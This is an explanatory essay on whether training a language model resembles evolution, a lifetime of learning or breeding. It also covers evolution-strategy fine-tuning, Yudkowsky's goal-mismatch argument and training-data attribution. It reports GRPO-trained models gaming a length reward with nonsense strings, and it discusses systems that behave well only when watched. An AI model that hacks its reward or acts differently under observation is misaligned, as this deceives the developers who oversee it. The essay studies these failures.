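Generating noise for billions of weights also takes a lot of computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) presents a method that produces the noise by multiplying thin matrices. In the thinnest case, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that the method still recovers the exact gradient on average when the objective is quadratic. Under a simple local model, the method adds only 0.098% to the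 sampling variance at a width of 4,096.

### Progress when every mutant is worse

Despite their name, evolution strategies don't depend on the survival of the fittest copy. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on small Sudoku puzzles or arithmetic and counted how many of its 30 noisy copies beat the original. Partway through training, the number fell to zero and stayed at or near it, yet the original kept improving.

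Suppose, for example, that noise of a certain length lowers every copy's score by 10 points, and that one copy gains a point from its direction while another loses one. They score 9 and 11 points below the original, but the difference between them still identifies the better direction. A step in that direction one twentieth as long gains 0.05 points. The reduction due to length is proportional to the square of the length, so it shrinks from 10 points to 0.025, which is less than the gain, and the original improves. In a model with billions of weights, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so they lower the scores by nearly the same amount and the ranking of the copies remains informative.

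When Dailey and colleagues made the noise small enough for some copies to beat the original, training made much less progress. Moving toward the single best of the 30 copies worked, but not as well as averaging them all. In nature, a parent type that is fitter than all its mutants persists. An evolution strategy instead builds a new network that differs from every copy.

### Fine-tuning the same model in two ways

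Comparing evolution strategies with gradient methods is the cleanest available test of whether the optimiser affects what a model learns, because both adjust the weights directly and can start from the same model with the same rewards. The gradient method in these experiments is usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses backpropagation and scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question.

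In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the weights of billion-weight language models with an evolution strategy, using 30 copies. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with about 21 for GRPO.

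Later experiments found that the difference was smaller or reversed. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO did better than the evolution strategy in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were four points or less, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with the evolution strategy. Hoy and colleagues obtained nearly equal scores from the two methods with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The first four rows of the table give accuracy after training on a single task, and the rest describe the model after it learned all four in turn.

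| | Before training | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| General knowledge, after all four | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions, after all four | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance moved by the weights | 0 | 173 | 1.84 |

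The evolution strategy used 3.7 times as much computation, so the scores don't show that it is as efficient. Running it three times as long on each task raised all four single-task scores, but the model then lost much more of its performance on earlier tasks when trained on the tasks in sequence.

The two methods moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, and the evolution strategy moved them 87 to 107 times as far. Even so, every tested mix of the two sets of final weights performed about as well as either original model, or better. The networks differ mostly in directions that have little effect on the tasks they were trained on.

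Abdi and colleagues found that those directions do matter for other tasks. While one of their models learned Countdown with the evolution strategy, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10%. It kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off, whereas it stayed stable under GRPO. GRPO also left about 95% of the weights virtually unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

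Ba and colleagues dispute this explanation. Using the same amount of computation, their evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other skills. Performance on the trained task stayed broadly the same when they reset most of the changed weights, starting with those that had changed least. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task and did see general knowledge decline, which fits that account. The evidence is still thin, because Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with one trained task and one test, but the distance the weights move is by itself a poor guide to what a model has forgotten.

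The methods also left the models with different ranges of answers. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model was right on its first attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. For a Llama model with three billion weights, averaged over six tests, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 44.1% to 47.1% but lowered the 32-attempt figure from 78.6% to 77.0%. The evolution strategy raised both, to 45.9% and 80.4%. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the evolution strategy lowered first-attempt accuracy from 60.1% to 59.6%. GRPO seems to concentrate on answers the model already tends to give, while the evolution strategy preserves more alternatives.

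The most striking difference in behaviour came when Qiu and colleagues scored a model only on how close the length of its answer was to that of the shortest correct one. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, although they had no such penalty and earned similar rewards. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small changes to the weights of a network that exploits the reward in this way usually lower its score, so a method that optimises the average score of many randomly altered copies tends to avoid such networks. They had not tested this directly.

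These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the gradient. GRPO varies a model's answers while evolution strategies vary its weights, so some of the differences could come from where the randomness enters. Every model had also been pretrained by gradient descent. But the results count against the simplest form of the predictability claim. With the same starting model and the same rewards, the two methods reached similar scores on the trained task but produced different side effects, even though both adjusted the weights directly. Predicting those side effects requires knowing the optimiser as well as the data.

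### What natural selection does differently

Evolution strategies leave out much of the biology of natural selection. A developer normally fixes the scoring rule in advance, while an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings and on what other organisms do. A trait that helps only while it is rare may neither spread to the whole population nor disappear. If type A has an advantage over B, B over C, and C over A, the population can cycle among them without lasting improvement, as the weights did in one run of curl descent. Some AI training is closer to natural selection in this respect, such as when a program learns by playing against versions of itself.

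The formula for the average also understates the role of chance in a finite population. If the number of offspring varies at random, a new variant that starts in one individual and gives it 10% more offspring on average still dies out about four times in five. Chance plays no such role in gradient descent, but it does in evolution strategies, because they try only a few of the possible directions.

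Sexual species also mix the genes of two parents. The weighted averaging in an evolution strategy is loosely similar, but it blends all the copies in proportion to their scores, whereas a child inherits some gene variants from one parent and some from the other. In the split population of two-weight networks, a child with w1 = 1 from one group and w2 = −1 from the other would output −1 and have a loss of 2, worse than the 0.5 of a network whose weights are both zero. Mixing therefore favours gene variants that work well in many combinations, and gradient descent has no similar pressure.

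The largest difference is that selection acts on a genome. In the discussion that CuriousApe11 started, one participant compared evolution to gradient descent on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly distinguish evolution as a way of choosing a network's starting point from genetic algorithms, in which selection does all the optimising.

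Learning can weaken selection by removing much of the genome's effect on performance. Suppose a gene sets the starting value of w1 at 0.19 in some animals and 0.21 in others, with w2 starting at 2 in both. Before learning, their losses differ by 0.024. After five steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the losses fall to 0.00078 and 0.00067, and the difference is about 230 times smaller. If only performance after learning affects reproduction, selection on that gene becomes weaker by the same factor.

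## Is training an AI more like evolution, a lifetime of learning or breeding?

Gradient descent and synaptic plasticity both adjust connections directly, but natural selection does not. In debates about AI, people mostly care about this difference because it may affect whether a system rewarded for one thing in training ends up with that goal, a similar one or a quite different one.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

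In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that training hard on an exact loss does not by itself create a system that represents that loss and keeps pursuing it in new situations. He pointed out that natural selection favoured one simple quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, throughout human history, but hardly anyone tries to maximise it. People want love, friendship and children, and many use contraception.

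Suppose that in a population without contraception, some people want sex, others want as many descendants as possible, and people in both groups have six children. Selection cannot favour either group, because it acts only on the number of offspring. Once contraception is available, people in the first group may have two children while those in the second still have six. The difference in motives had no effect on fitness until the environment changed.

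Yudkowsky expects an AI's skills to carry over to new situations better than its goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects. A goal that earns a low loss on every training case gets no such correction, even if it would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. He adds that the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for appeared late. It came with the burst of technology that followed farming, rather than immediately with farming itself, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, so tests at an earlier stage would have missed it.

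Evolution shows that such a mismatch is possible, and even a 2026 essay called *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. But we need a further reason to conclude that AI training will probably end the same way. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, gives the usual reason, which is that human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. The character admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson, and most of the dispute is about whether that is true.

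Some critics also deny that people have strayed very far from pursuing fitness, since there are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves, and that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less effort for building the civilisation that let the population grow. These points are about the results of human motives and don't show that people want fitness itself. In many rich countries, where contraception is easy to get, people have too few children to replace themselves.

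### What evolution shaped

Byrnes had already argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the comparison pairs the wrong things. He compares the engineers to evolution, the training code they write to the genome, the training run to a lifetime of learning, and the trained network to an adult's way of thinking.

Byrnes's argument was about how developers will build general AI. Automatic search works well for finding programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as an image classifier. A learning algorithm follows a few general principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. People have therefore written the learning algorithms themselves and left the knowledge to training, and Byrnes expected this to continue.

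In an essay of 2022, Pope applied a similar mapping to values. The two processes reach behaviour by different routes:

natural selection → genome → learning process and reward circuits → connections → behaviour

gradient descent → connections → behaviour

On this view, someone who already knows a person's learning process, reward circuits and experiences would learn nothing more about that person's values from evolutionary history. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare natural selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the objective used to train the algorithm, but this difficulty is little evidence about what happens when developers train a network directly.

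Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value fitness as such. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so nobody could learn to care about it, and people did not differ in how much they cared. With no variance in this concern, the formula for selection on small differences gives

change in average concern for fitness ≈ 0 · slope = 0

however useful such a concern would have been.

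Language models don't face this obstacle. Their training data can include descriptions of what their developers want, and a current model can easily explain inclusive genetic fitness. But a model can understand a goal without having it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The human case is a weaker guide to AI because the missing concept explains much of it, but that doesn't settle what a model will value.

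Pope's other reasons are that the evidence about human learning is better than the evidence about human evolution. Humans evolved once, under pressures that biologists cannot reconstruct in detail, whereas billions of people are learning now and researchers can study them. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than we might expect from so many people, because they all have similar reward circuits and probably similar learning rules. Comparing them shows a lot about the effects of experience but little about what a very different reward would produce.

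In the 2022 essay, Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how goals relate to training, giving about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics, game theory and machine learning. Pope described these weights as not very deeply considered, and later added that they had shifted a lot toward machine learning results.

The comparison with a lifetime of learning is not entirely reassuring either. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible if it also killed a member of their family. Past rewards helped to form their values, but they don't simply pursue reward. Pope accepts this, but argues that the relationship between reward and human values is still much more orderly than the one between fitness and human values. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe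 them out after gaining great power. The button example still supports part of Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it shows that direct adjustment can also produce a learner that does not pursue the signal that trained it.

In the 2023 essay, Pope adds that each person learns from scratch, so ancestral and modern people are like two training runs on different data, rather than one trained mind tested in a new environment, and we should expect different results. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this is not very reassuring, because developers also keep training new systems on new data with new methods. If the outcome depends on the details of each run, any run could go wrong. Pope's point still makes the contraception example poor evidence about how a finished network behaves when its inputs change. Adults who grew up without reliable contraception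 and then started using it would be a closer parallel, but they are evidence about a lifetime of learning, not about evolution.

### The genomic bottleneck

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how narrow the genomic bottleneck is. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion bases · 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Yudkowsky and Soares give the same figure and note that much of this DNA is repetitive. Patel's figure of three gigabytes would be right if each letter took up a whole byte. According to Byrnes, the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome were used to specify these synapses, it would hold less than one bit for every 16,000 of them.

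The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up

405 billion weights · 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

This is 1,080 times as much as the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares also estimate that natural selection gained only a few bits per generation in our ancestors, and that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of data than selection did in a thousand generations.

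These figures measure storage, which can be much larger than the information it holds. Byrnes corrected his own comparison for this reason, since a perfectly regular grid of synapses would contain no information, however many synapses it had. A reader of Buckman's essay similarly suggests that the real core of a language model is much smaller than its number of weights implies. But the gap between the figures is so large that even a much lower estimate of the information in an adult brain would leave most of its detail to growth and experience.

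Barnett and colleagues argue that the bottleneck gives selection only coarse control over an animal's motives. If so, the mismatch between what humans want and what evolution selected for would be weak evidence about gradient descent, which can adjust every connection. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in *AGI Ruin* and replied that such critics rely on processes that have never produced general intelligence and give little weight to the one that has.

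This reply is a reason to take the human case seriously. It doesn't explain why a mismatch caused by the bottleneck should also appear in a process without one. The abstract argument about goals is a better defence, because two goals can earn the same training loss whether or not there is a genome. (Yudkowsky and Soares also draw the opposite moral from the bottleneck, that a process with so much room has less need of simple solutions such as real friendliness.)

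The two-level structure is also central to a dispute about sudden gains in ability. Some writers expect AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly become much more general and its good behaviour fails to keep up, as they think happened with humans. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which preserved some of the learning that was previously lost at death. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while the genome gets only one round of selection. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes. AI developers can't make a similar gain, since they already put most of their computation into training the network itself.

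Critics answer that many animals pass on some of what they learn, such as by imitation, so the ability to pass on more may not be what set humans apart. The decisive step could have been a particular invention, such as symbolic language, that started a new kind of search through ideas. Pope replies that the older ways of passing on learning were already transmitting about as much as they could. The historical evidence doesn't show which account is right. If the critics are right, Pope's explanation of the leap fails, but selection would still have acted on human values only through the genome.

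### Networks that evolve before they learn

Researchers can also build the two-level process and see what it produces. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, started with a population of small networks. Each generation went through the same steps:

1. Every network trained briefly by gradient descent.
2. The program scored the networks after this training.
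3. The best networks produced offspring, which inherited the weights their parents had started with, plus random noise.

Nothing a network learned passed to its offspring, so selection favoured starting weights that made learning easier.

In one task, the networks had to learn the attributes of various plants, birds and fish. A network with random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required standard. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148. Selection had made the networks learn faster, but they were no better at the task before training. This fits the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning on evolution, which can lead selection to favour animals that learn useful skills quickly.

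Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. The evolved networks came to separate categories at all levels at the same time.

In another task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the evolved networks lasted about five time steps, no better than untrained ones, while networks trained in the usual way lasted the full 1,000. But evolution had affected the evolved networks' behaviour without improving their scores: on individual moves, they chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would explain.

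These experiments show that a starting state can greatly change what gradient descent does next. They are weaker evidence about the genomic bottleneck, because the "genome" was the full set of starting weights. Midler and Vazquez describe earlier work that did simulate a bottleneck, but in that work offspring inherited weights their parents had learned, which is not how evolution mainly works. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, call the evidence incomplete and question how far the method differs from earlier ones. The figure of 148 also did not vary between runs, so it may describe a single line of descent.

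Selection can act on learning even if everyone ends up equally skilled. In a model by Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, every task a child fails carries a risk of death, so that

log fitness = sum, over all the tasks of childhood, of log(chance of surviving the task)

Suppose a slow learner's chances of surviving three tasks are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and a fast learner's are 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99. Both finish with the same skill, but about 88% of fast learners survive all three, compared with 85% of slow ones. If mistakes during learning are dangerous, selection favours genes that speed up learning.

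Grimmer also estimates that a single line of our ancestors, from parent to child, would have heard 730 billion words over 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. That is more than twice the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, which makes the amount of text language models need look less strange. But very little of what those ancestors heard could have reached the genome. A hundred thousand years is about 5,000 generations of 20 years. If selection added five bits of information to the genome in each generation, the total would be 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes. GPT-3's training, by contrast, used every token to adjust the weights.

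### Buckman's mapping

Buckman agrees with Pope that two stages shape a person, evolution and a lifetime of learning. He compares AI training to the first and in-context learning to the second, mainly because training looks so unlike human learning. Teaching a trained network a new skill by changing its weights takes a large dataset, while a person can often learn one from an explanation or a few examples, as a language model can from its input.

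The mapping also fits because what a model works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or trains on it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Experiments by Russin and colleagues support part of the mapping too, since in-context learning reproduced the advantage people get from practising simple rules in blocks.

But Buckman's mapping fails on direct adjustment, which training and human learning share but evolution and in-context learning lack. Buckman himself names two other weaknesses. Large models have more weights than human DNA could store, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests training may store more in the weights than biology has stored in DNA.

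Babies may begin with so little knowledge because the genome is too small to hold much. Byrnes pointed out that the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome has no room for an encyclopedia, so a brain could understand the world only by learning about it. A language model does have room, so Byrnes doubted that training would produce a system that starts with broad knowledge and can also extend it indefinitely without further changes to its weights. He conceded that if it did, the comparison with evolution might be sound.

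That concession matters more now than it did in 2021, when GPT-3 was his example, because models have since become much better at working through new problems within their input. If a system forms important aims while doing this, its weights would have shaped the process that produced those aims instead of fixing the aims themselves. The path from training to behaviour would again have two levels, a structure Pope considers peculiar to evolution, though the outer level would contain far more information.

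### Breeding

Neither evolution nor a lifetime of learning has a counterpart to the developer, who decides what to reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this makes natural selection a relatively weak analogy, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He thinks people bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He adds that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme with care, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

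Dog breeders, for example, choose which animals reproduce and control much of the environment in which they judge them. After thousands of years of this, most dogs live peacefully with people, and many of the breeds that attack more readily were bred for aggression. Breeders wanted particular kinds of behaviour, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure for not trying to maximise their genetic fitness.

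A person can seek out some experiences and avoid others, but they can't decide what their reward circuits respond to, and those circuits sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good. Parents and teachers can add praise and punishment, but these work only through the same circuits. A developer, by contrast, can give a high reward to any behaviour that a person or program can recognise, including behaviour that no ancestral environment would have favoured.

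In other respects, breeding is a poor match. Breeders work through the genome and have to wait for useful variation to appear. They also start with a working animal, whereas pretraining starts with random weights. Wolves, for example, were already social before anyone bred dogs from them. Fine-tuning is closer to breeding in this respect, because it starts from a model that already has many abilities and habits.

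Choosing the reward doesn't remove the problem that Yudkowsky described, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. A dog that likes people and a dog that has learned to behave when people are watching might do equally well in a test, just as the two motives in the earlier example led to the same number of children. Breeders could add tests in which no one seems to be watching, and developers can do something similar. Christiano's conclusion is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's but also more tentative, since it depends on how well the tests separate the motives.

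### How well does each comparison fit?

The table checks the comparisons on four points. "Training" means the training of a language model.

| Comparison | What changes | Where the reward comes from | Starting state | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and evolution | Different: weights, against the frequencies of gene variants | Different: developers choose the loss, but nobody chooses fitness | Different: random weights, against organisms that already work | Closer in exposure, but very little of it reaches the genome |
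| Training and a human lifetime | Similar: connections that produce behaviour | Partly similar: both learn from errors and rewards, but genes build a brain's reward circuits | Different in pretraining, closer in fine-tuning | Very different: trillions of tokens, against tens of millions of words in childhood |
| In-context learning and a human lifetime | Different: temporary activity, against synapses | Different: usually no reward signal, only the input | Different: broad knowledge, against a newborn's | Similar: a few examples can be enough |
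| Training and breeding | Different: weights, against the frequencies of gene variants | Similar: someone chooses what to reward | Different in pretraining, closer in fine-tuning | Different: breeding gets little information from each generation |

The importance of each of these points depends on the question. How finely a process can shape motives depends mostly on what it changes, and a human lifetime of learning is the best match for training in that respect. Whether anyone can correct a process that is going wrong depends on who controls the reward and the data, and here breeding is the closer comparison. The amount of data matters most for how efficiently a system learns, and has little bearing on whether its goals match its loss.

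Two processes that match on one point can also differ on another that matters. For example, a child and a network both learn through changes in their connections, but a child starts with evolved social instincts. If a child's upbringing reliably produces kindness, some of that reliability may come from the instincts. A developer who copied the upbringing with a network that started from random weights could get a different result. This seriously weakens inferences from human learning to AI, even if gradient descent and synaptic plasticity follow exactly the same rule. Pretraining on human writing might supply some of what the instincts provide, but the comparison can't show how much.

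### Has direct evidence made the analogies obsolete?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people should stop using these analogies now that there are real models to study. In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI, but researchers can now train a system by a particular method and observe how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but once a war is under way, even poor reports from it are better evidence of its casualties than that general fact. The essay offers no better analogy and suggests that there may be none.

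One reader replied that the argument about AI never depended on evolution, which is just one illustration. A low loss shows that a system does well on its training data but not how it does so, so it does not determine what the system will do elsewhere. This reply is right about the logic, but it makes the claim much weaker. Several possibilities are consistent with a low loss, and researchers need evidence about gradient descent to learn which of them it tends to find.

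A better reason to keep the analogies is that the systems people worry about most do not exist yet. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than those developers could safely test, and the good behaviour of current models may not continue that far. But evidence from evolution is even less direct, because it involves a different kind of optimiser, a different object and a different source of reward. The analogies can still suggest failures to look for, such as a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar conditions, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely those failures are. Researchers can remove a training example, retrain the network and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without contraception or repeat a childhood with one experience removed.

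## Can the effect of a training example be calculated?

For a large model, retraining without one example takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers try to calculate the example's effect instead. Direct weight adjustment makes this possible in principle, because every training step changes the weights by a known formula.

### One training step

Suppose a network takes one small step of gradient descent on an example z. To find how much its output on another input x' changes, multiply the change in each weight by the slope of the output on x' with respect to that weight, and add up the results. This gives

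change in output on x' ≈ −rate · (gradient of the output on x') · (gradient of the loss on z)

The dot between the two gradients is a dot product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and sums the products.

In the two-weight network with w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2, the loss on the usual training example has slopes of −1.2 and −0.12. For x' = 2, an input the network never trained on, the output is 0.8, and its slopes are w2 · x' = 4 for w1 and w1 · x' = 0.4 for w2. The dot product is 4 · (−1.2) + 0.4 · (−0.12) = −4.848, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts a rise of 0.485. After the step, the weights are 0.32 and 2.012 and the output is 1.288, a true rise of 0.488. The prediction is 0.003 too low because the output depends on the product of the weights and both changed at once.

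### When the gradients keep still

Over many steps, small errors of this kind add up, because the gradients themselves change as the weights move. The gradient of the loss on z is the error on z times the gradient of the output on z, so we can rewrite the formula as

change in output on x' ≈ −rate · kernel(x', z) · (error on z)

kernel(x', z) = (gradient of the output on x') · (gradient of the output on z)

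In the example, the kernel is 8.08 and the error is −0.6. The kernel measures how much a weight change that affects the network's output for one input also affects its output for another. The error is easy to update after each step, so if the kernel never changed, someone could calculate all of training in advance.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that this happens in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With so many weights, each needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the gradients hardly change. The kernel is then fixed from the start, and the training data determine the final output on any input through a standard formula. The claim that direct weight adjustment makes learned behaviour predictable would be true of such a network.

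In the two-weight network, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the starting weights. The kernel is x' · x · (w1² + w2²). If the weights start at 0.2 and 2, training with very small steps raises the sum of squares from 4.04 to about 4.44. If they start at 0.8 and 0.5, which give the same initial outputs, the sum rises from 0.89 to about 2.04. Suppose we predict the outputs by keeping the kernel at its starting value, with a learning rate of 0.1. For the first network, the predicted rise in output at x' = 2 after three steps is 0.95 and the true rise is 0.96. The second network needs ten steps to rise about as far, and by then the predicted rise is 0.73 and the true rise is 0.92.

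Theorists call training with a nearly constant kernel "lazy" and training that changes the kernel "rich". According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width together determine which occurs, and practical networks are often far from the lazy limit. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how the kernel changes in image classifiers (*Deep learning versus kernel learning*, 2020). It changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data and more slowly afterwards. Within three or four passes, the learned kernel outperformed the original by a factor of three. The calculation therefore fails early in training, when the network learns much of what makes it useful.

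### Why training on one answer changes another

The one-step formula has been most informative about fine-tuning. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula for this case:

change in log-probability on x' ≈ −rate · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x)

G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target, K is the kernel, and A reflects that raising one probability must lower others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares G to a force that A and K redirect toward other outputs.

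This account explains why an image classifier's prediction for a mislabelled training picture often moves toward the true label first and toward the wrong one later. Early in training, the errors on similar, correctly labelled pictures are large, and their combined effect moves the prediction toward the true label. As those errors shrink, the mislabelled picture's own label comes to have the largest effect. Ren used this pattern by training a second network on smoothed predictions from the early part of the first network's training. With 20% of the labels in a dataset scrambled, accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures rose from 30.5% to 40.8%.

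Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same reasoning to false statements by language models. Training a model on the answer to question B also makes phrases from that answer more likely elsewhere, because many of the same weights are involved. The model may then use a fact from B's answer when answering question A. Ren and Sutherland present this as a hypothesis about why fine-tuning strengthens certain kinds of false answer.

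Ren and Sutherland's better-known result, the squeezing effect, concerns training that lowers an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and training penalises only the third. A gradient step lowers the third answer's score and raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the leading answer gains most. With a step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities become 83%, 14% and 2%. The second answer drops from 20% to 14% even though the training example did not penalise it.

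It helps to explain why even preferred answers become less likely when direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs for too long. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, so that probability can fall only when the side effects of penalising the rejected answer are larger. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, traces the problem to rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. These should need little further correction, but DPO does not always reduce their gradients enough.

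Ren also describes a related problem in reinforcement learning with GRPO. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains some correct steps, and training penalises those too. Ren and collaborators used the one-step formula to identify the tokens where the penalty would do harm. Exempting those tokens improved average results on mathematics tests.

These explanations are stronger than after-the-fact ones because researchers can use the formula to predict which probabilities should rise or fall, then check those predictions during training. The explanations do rely on the kernel staying fairly stable, and the experiments used models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker condition for fine-tuning, that the relative influence of one example on others stays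 roughly constant.

### Influence functions

The one-step formula describes the effect of training on an example once. Influence functions estimate what would be different at the end of training if the example had been missing altogether. Statisticians developed them for simpler models, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The classical formula is

change in output on x' without z ≈ (gradient of the output on x') · (inverse Hessian) · (gradient of the loss on z)

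The Hessian is a table of how quickly each slope of the total loss changes as each weight changes. It describes how strongly the rest of the data limit how far one example can move the weights.

A model with a single weight, w, shows how the formula works. Suppose the output is w and the training targets are 1, 2 and 6. The total loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is lowest at the average, w = 3. Its Hessian is 3, because each example contributes 1. At w = 3, the slope of the loss on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change w by −3 / 3 = −1. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives w = 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate is poor because the removed example was a third of the data. With 100 examples, it would be only 1% too small.

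The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss has a simple bowl shape. These assumptions rarely hold for neural networks. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10^18 entries, so researchers approximate it. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that require less computation because they leave out the Hessian and only compare gradients.

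Adding up the influence of single examples can also give the wrong estimate of their influence as a group. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change little, while removing both may prevent the model from learning it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this redundancy as a weakness of its use of influence functions.

### Checking the calculation by retraining

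Training-data attribution methods estimate how training examples affect a model, and their standard test is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test example (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025, *MAGIC*). They repeat this for many random removals. The score is the rank correlation between the losses the method predicted and the actual losses, so 1 means that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

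The older approximations do badly on this test. The best one that Ilyas and Engstrom tried reached 0.25 on an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Such methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. They are also slow, taking 20 to 100 times as long as the method Ilyas and Engstrom proposed to explain a single prediction of the image classifier.

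Training is also partly random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how this affects the test:

measured score = (score without noise) / √(1 + noise ratio / retrainings per subset)

The noise ratio is the variation due to randomness in training divided by the variation due to the choice of data. For an image classifier of the same type, it was 3.43, so randomness mattered more than which subset of the data the model trained on. Even a perfect method would score only 0.48 if researchers retrained the model once per subset, and 0.77 if they averaged five retrainings. For the language model GPT-2, the ratio was 0.39, and the corresponding maximum scores would be 0.85 and 0.96. A low score can therefore result from a noisy test as well as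 from a bad method.

Averaging away the noise takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of the smallest GPT-2, averaged over 50 random seeds. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 models with 67 million weights each to check its influence scores, but cautions that this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. Tests on this scale aren't feasible for the largest language models.

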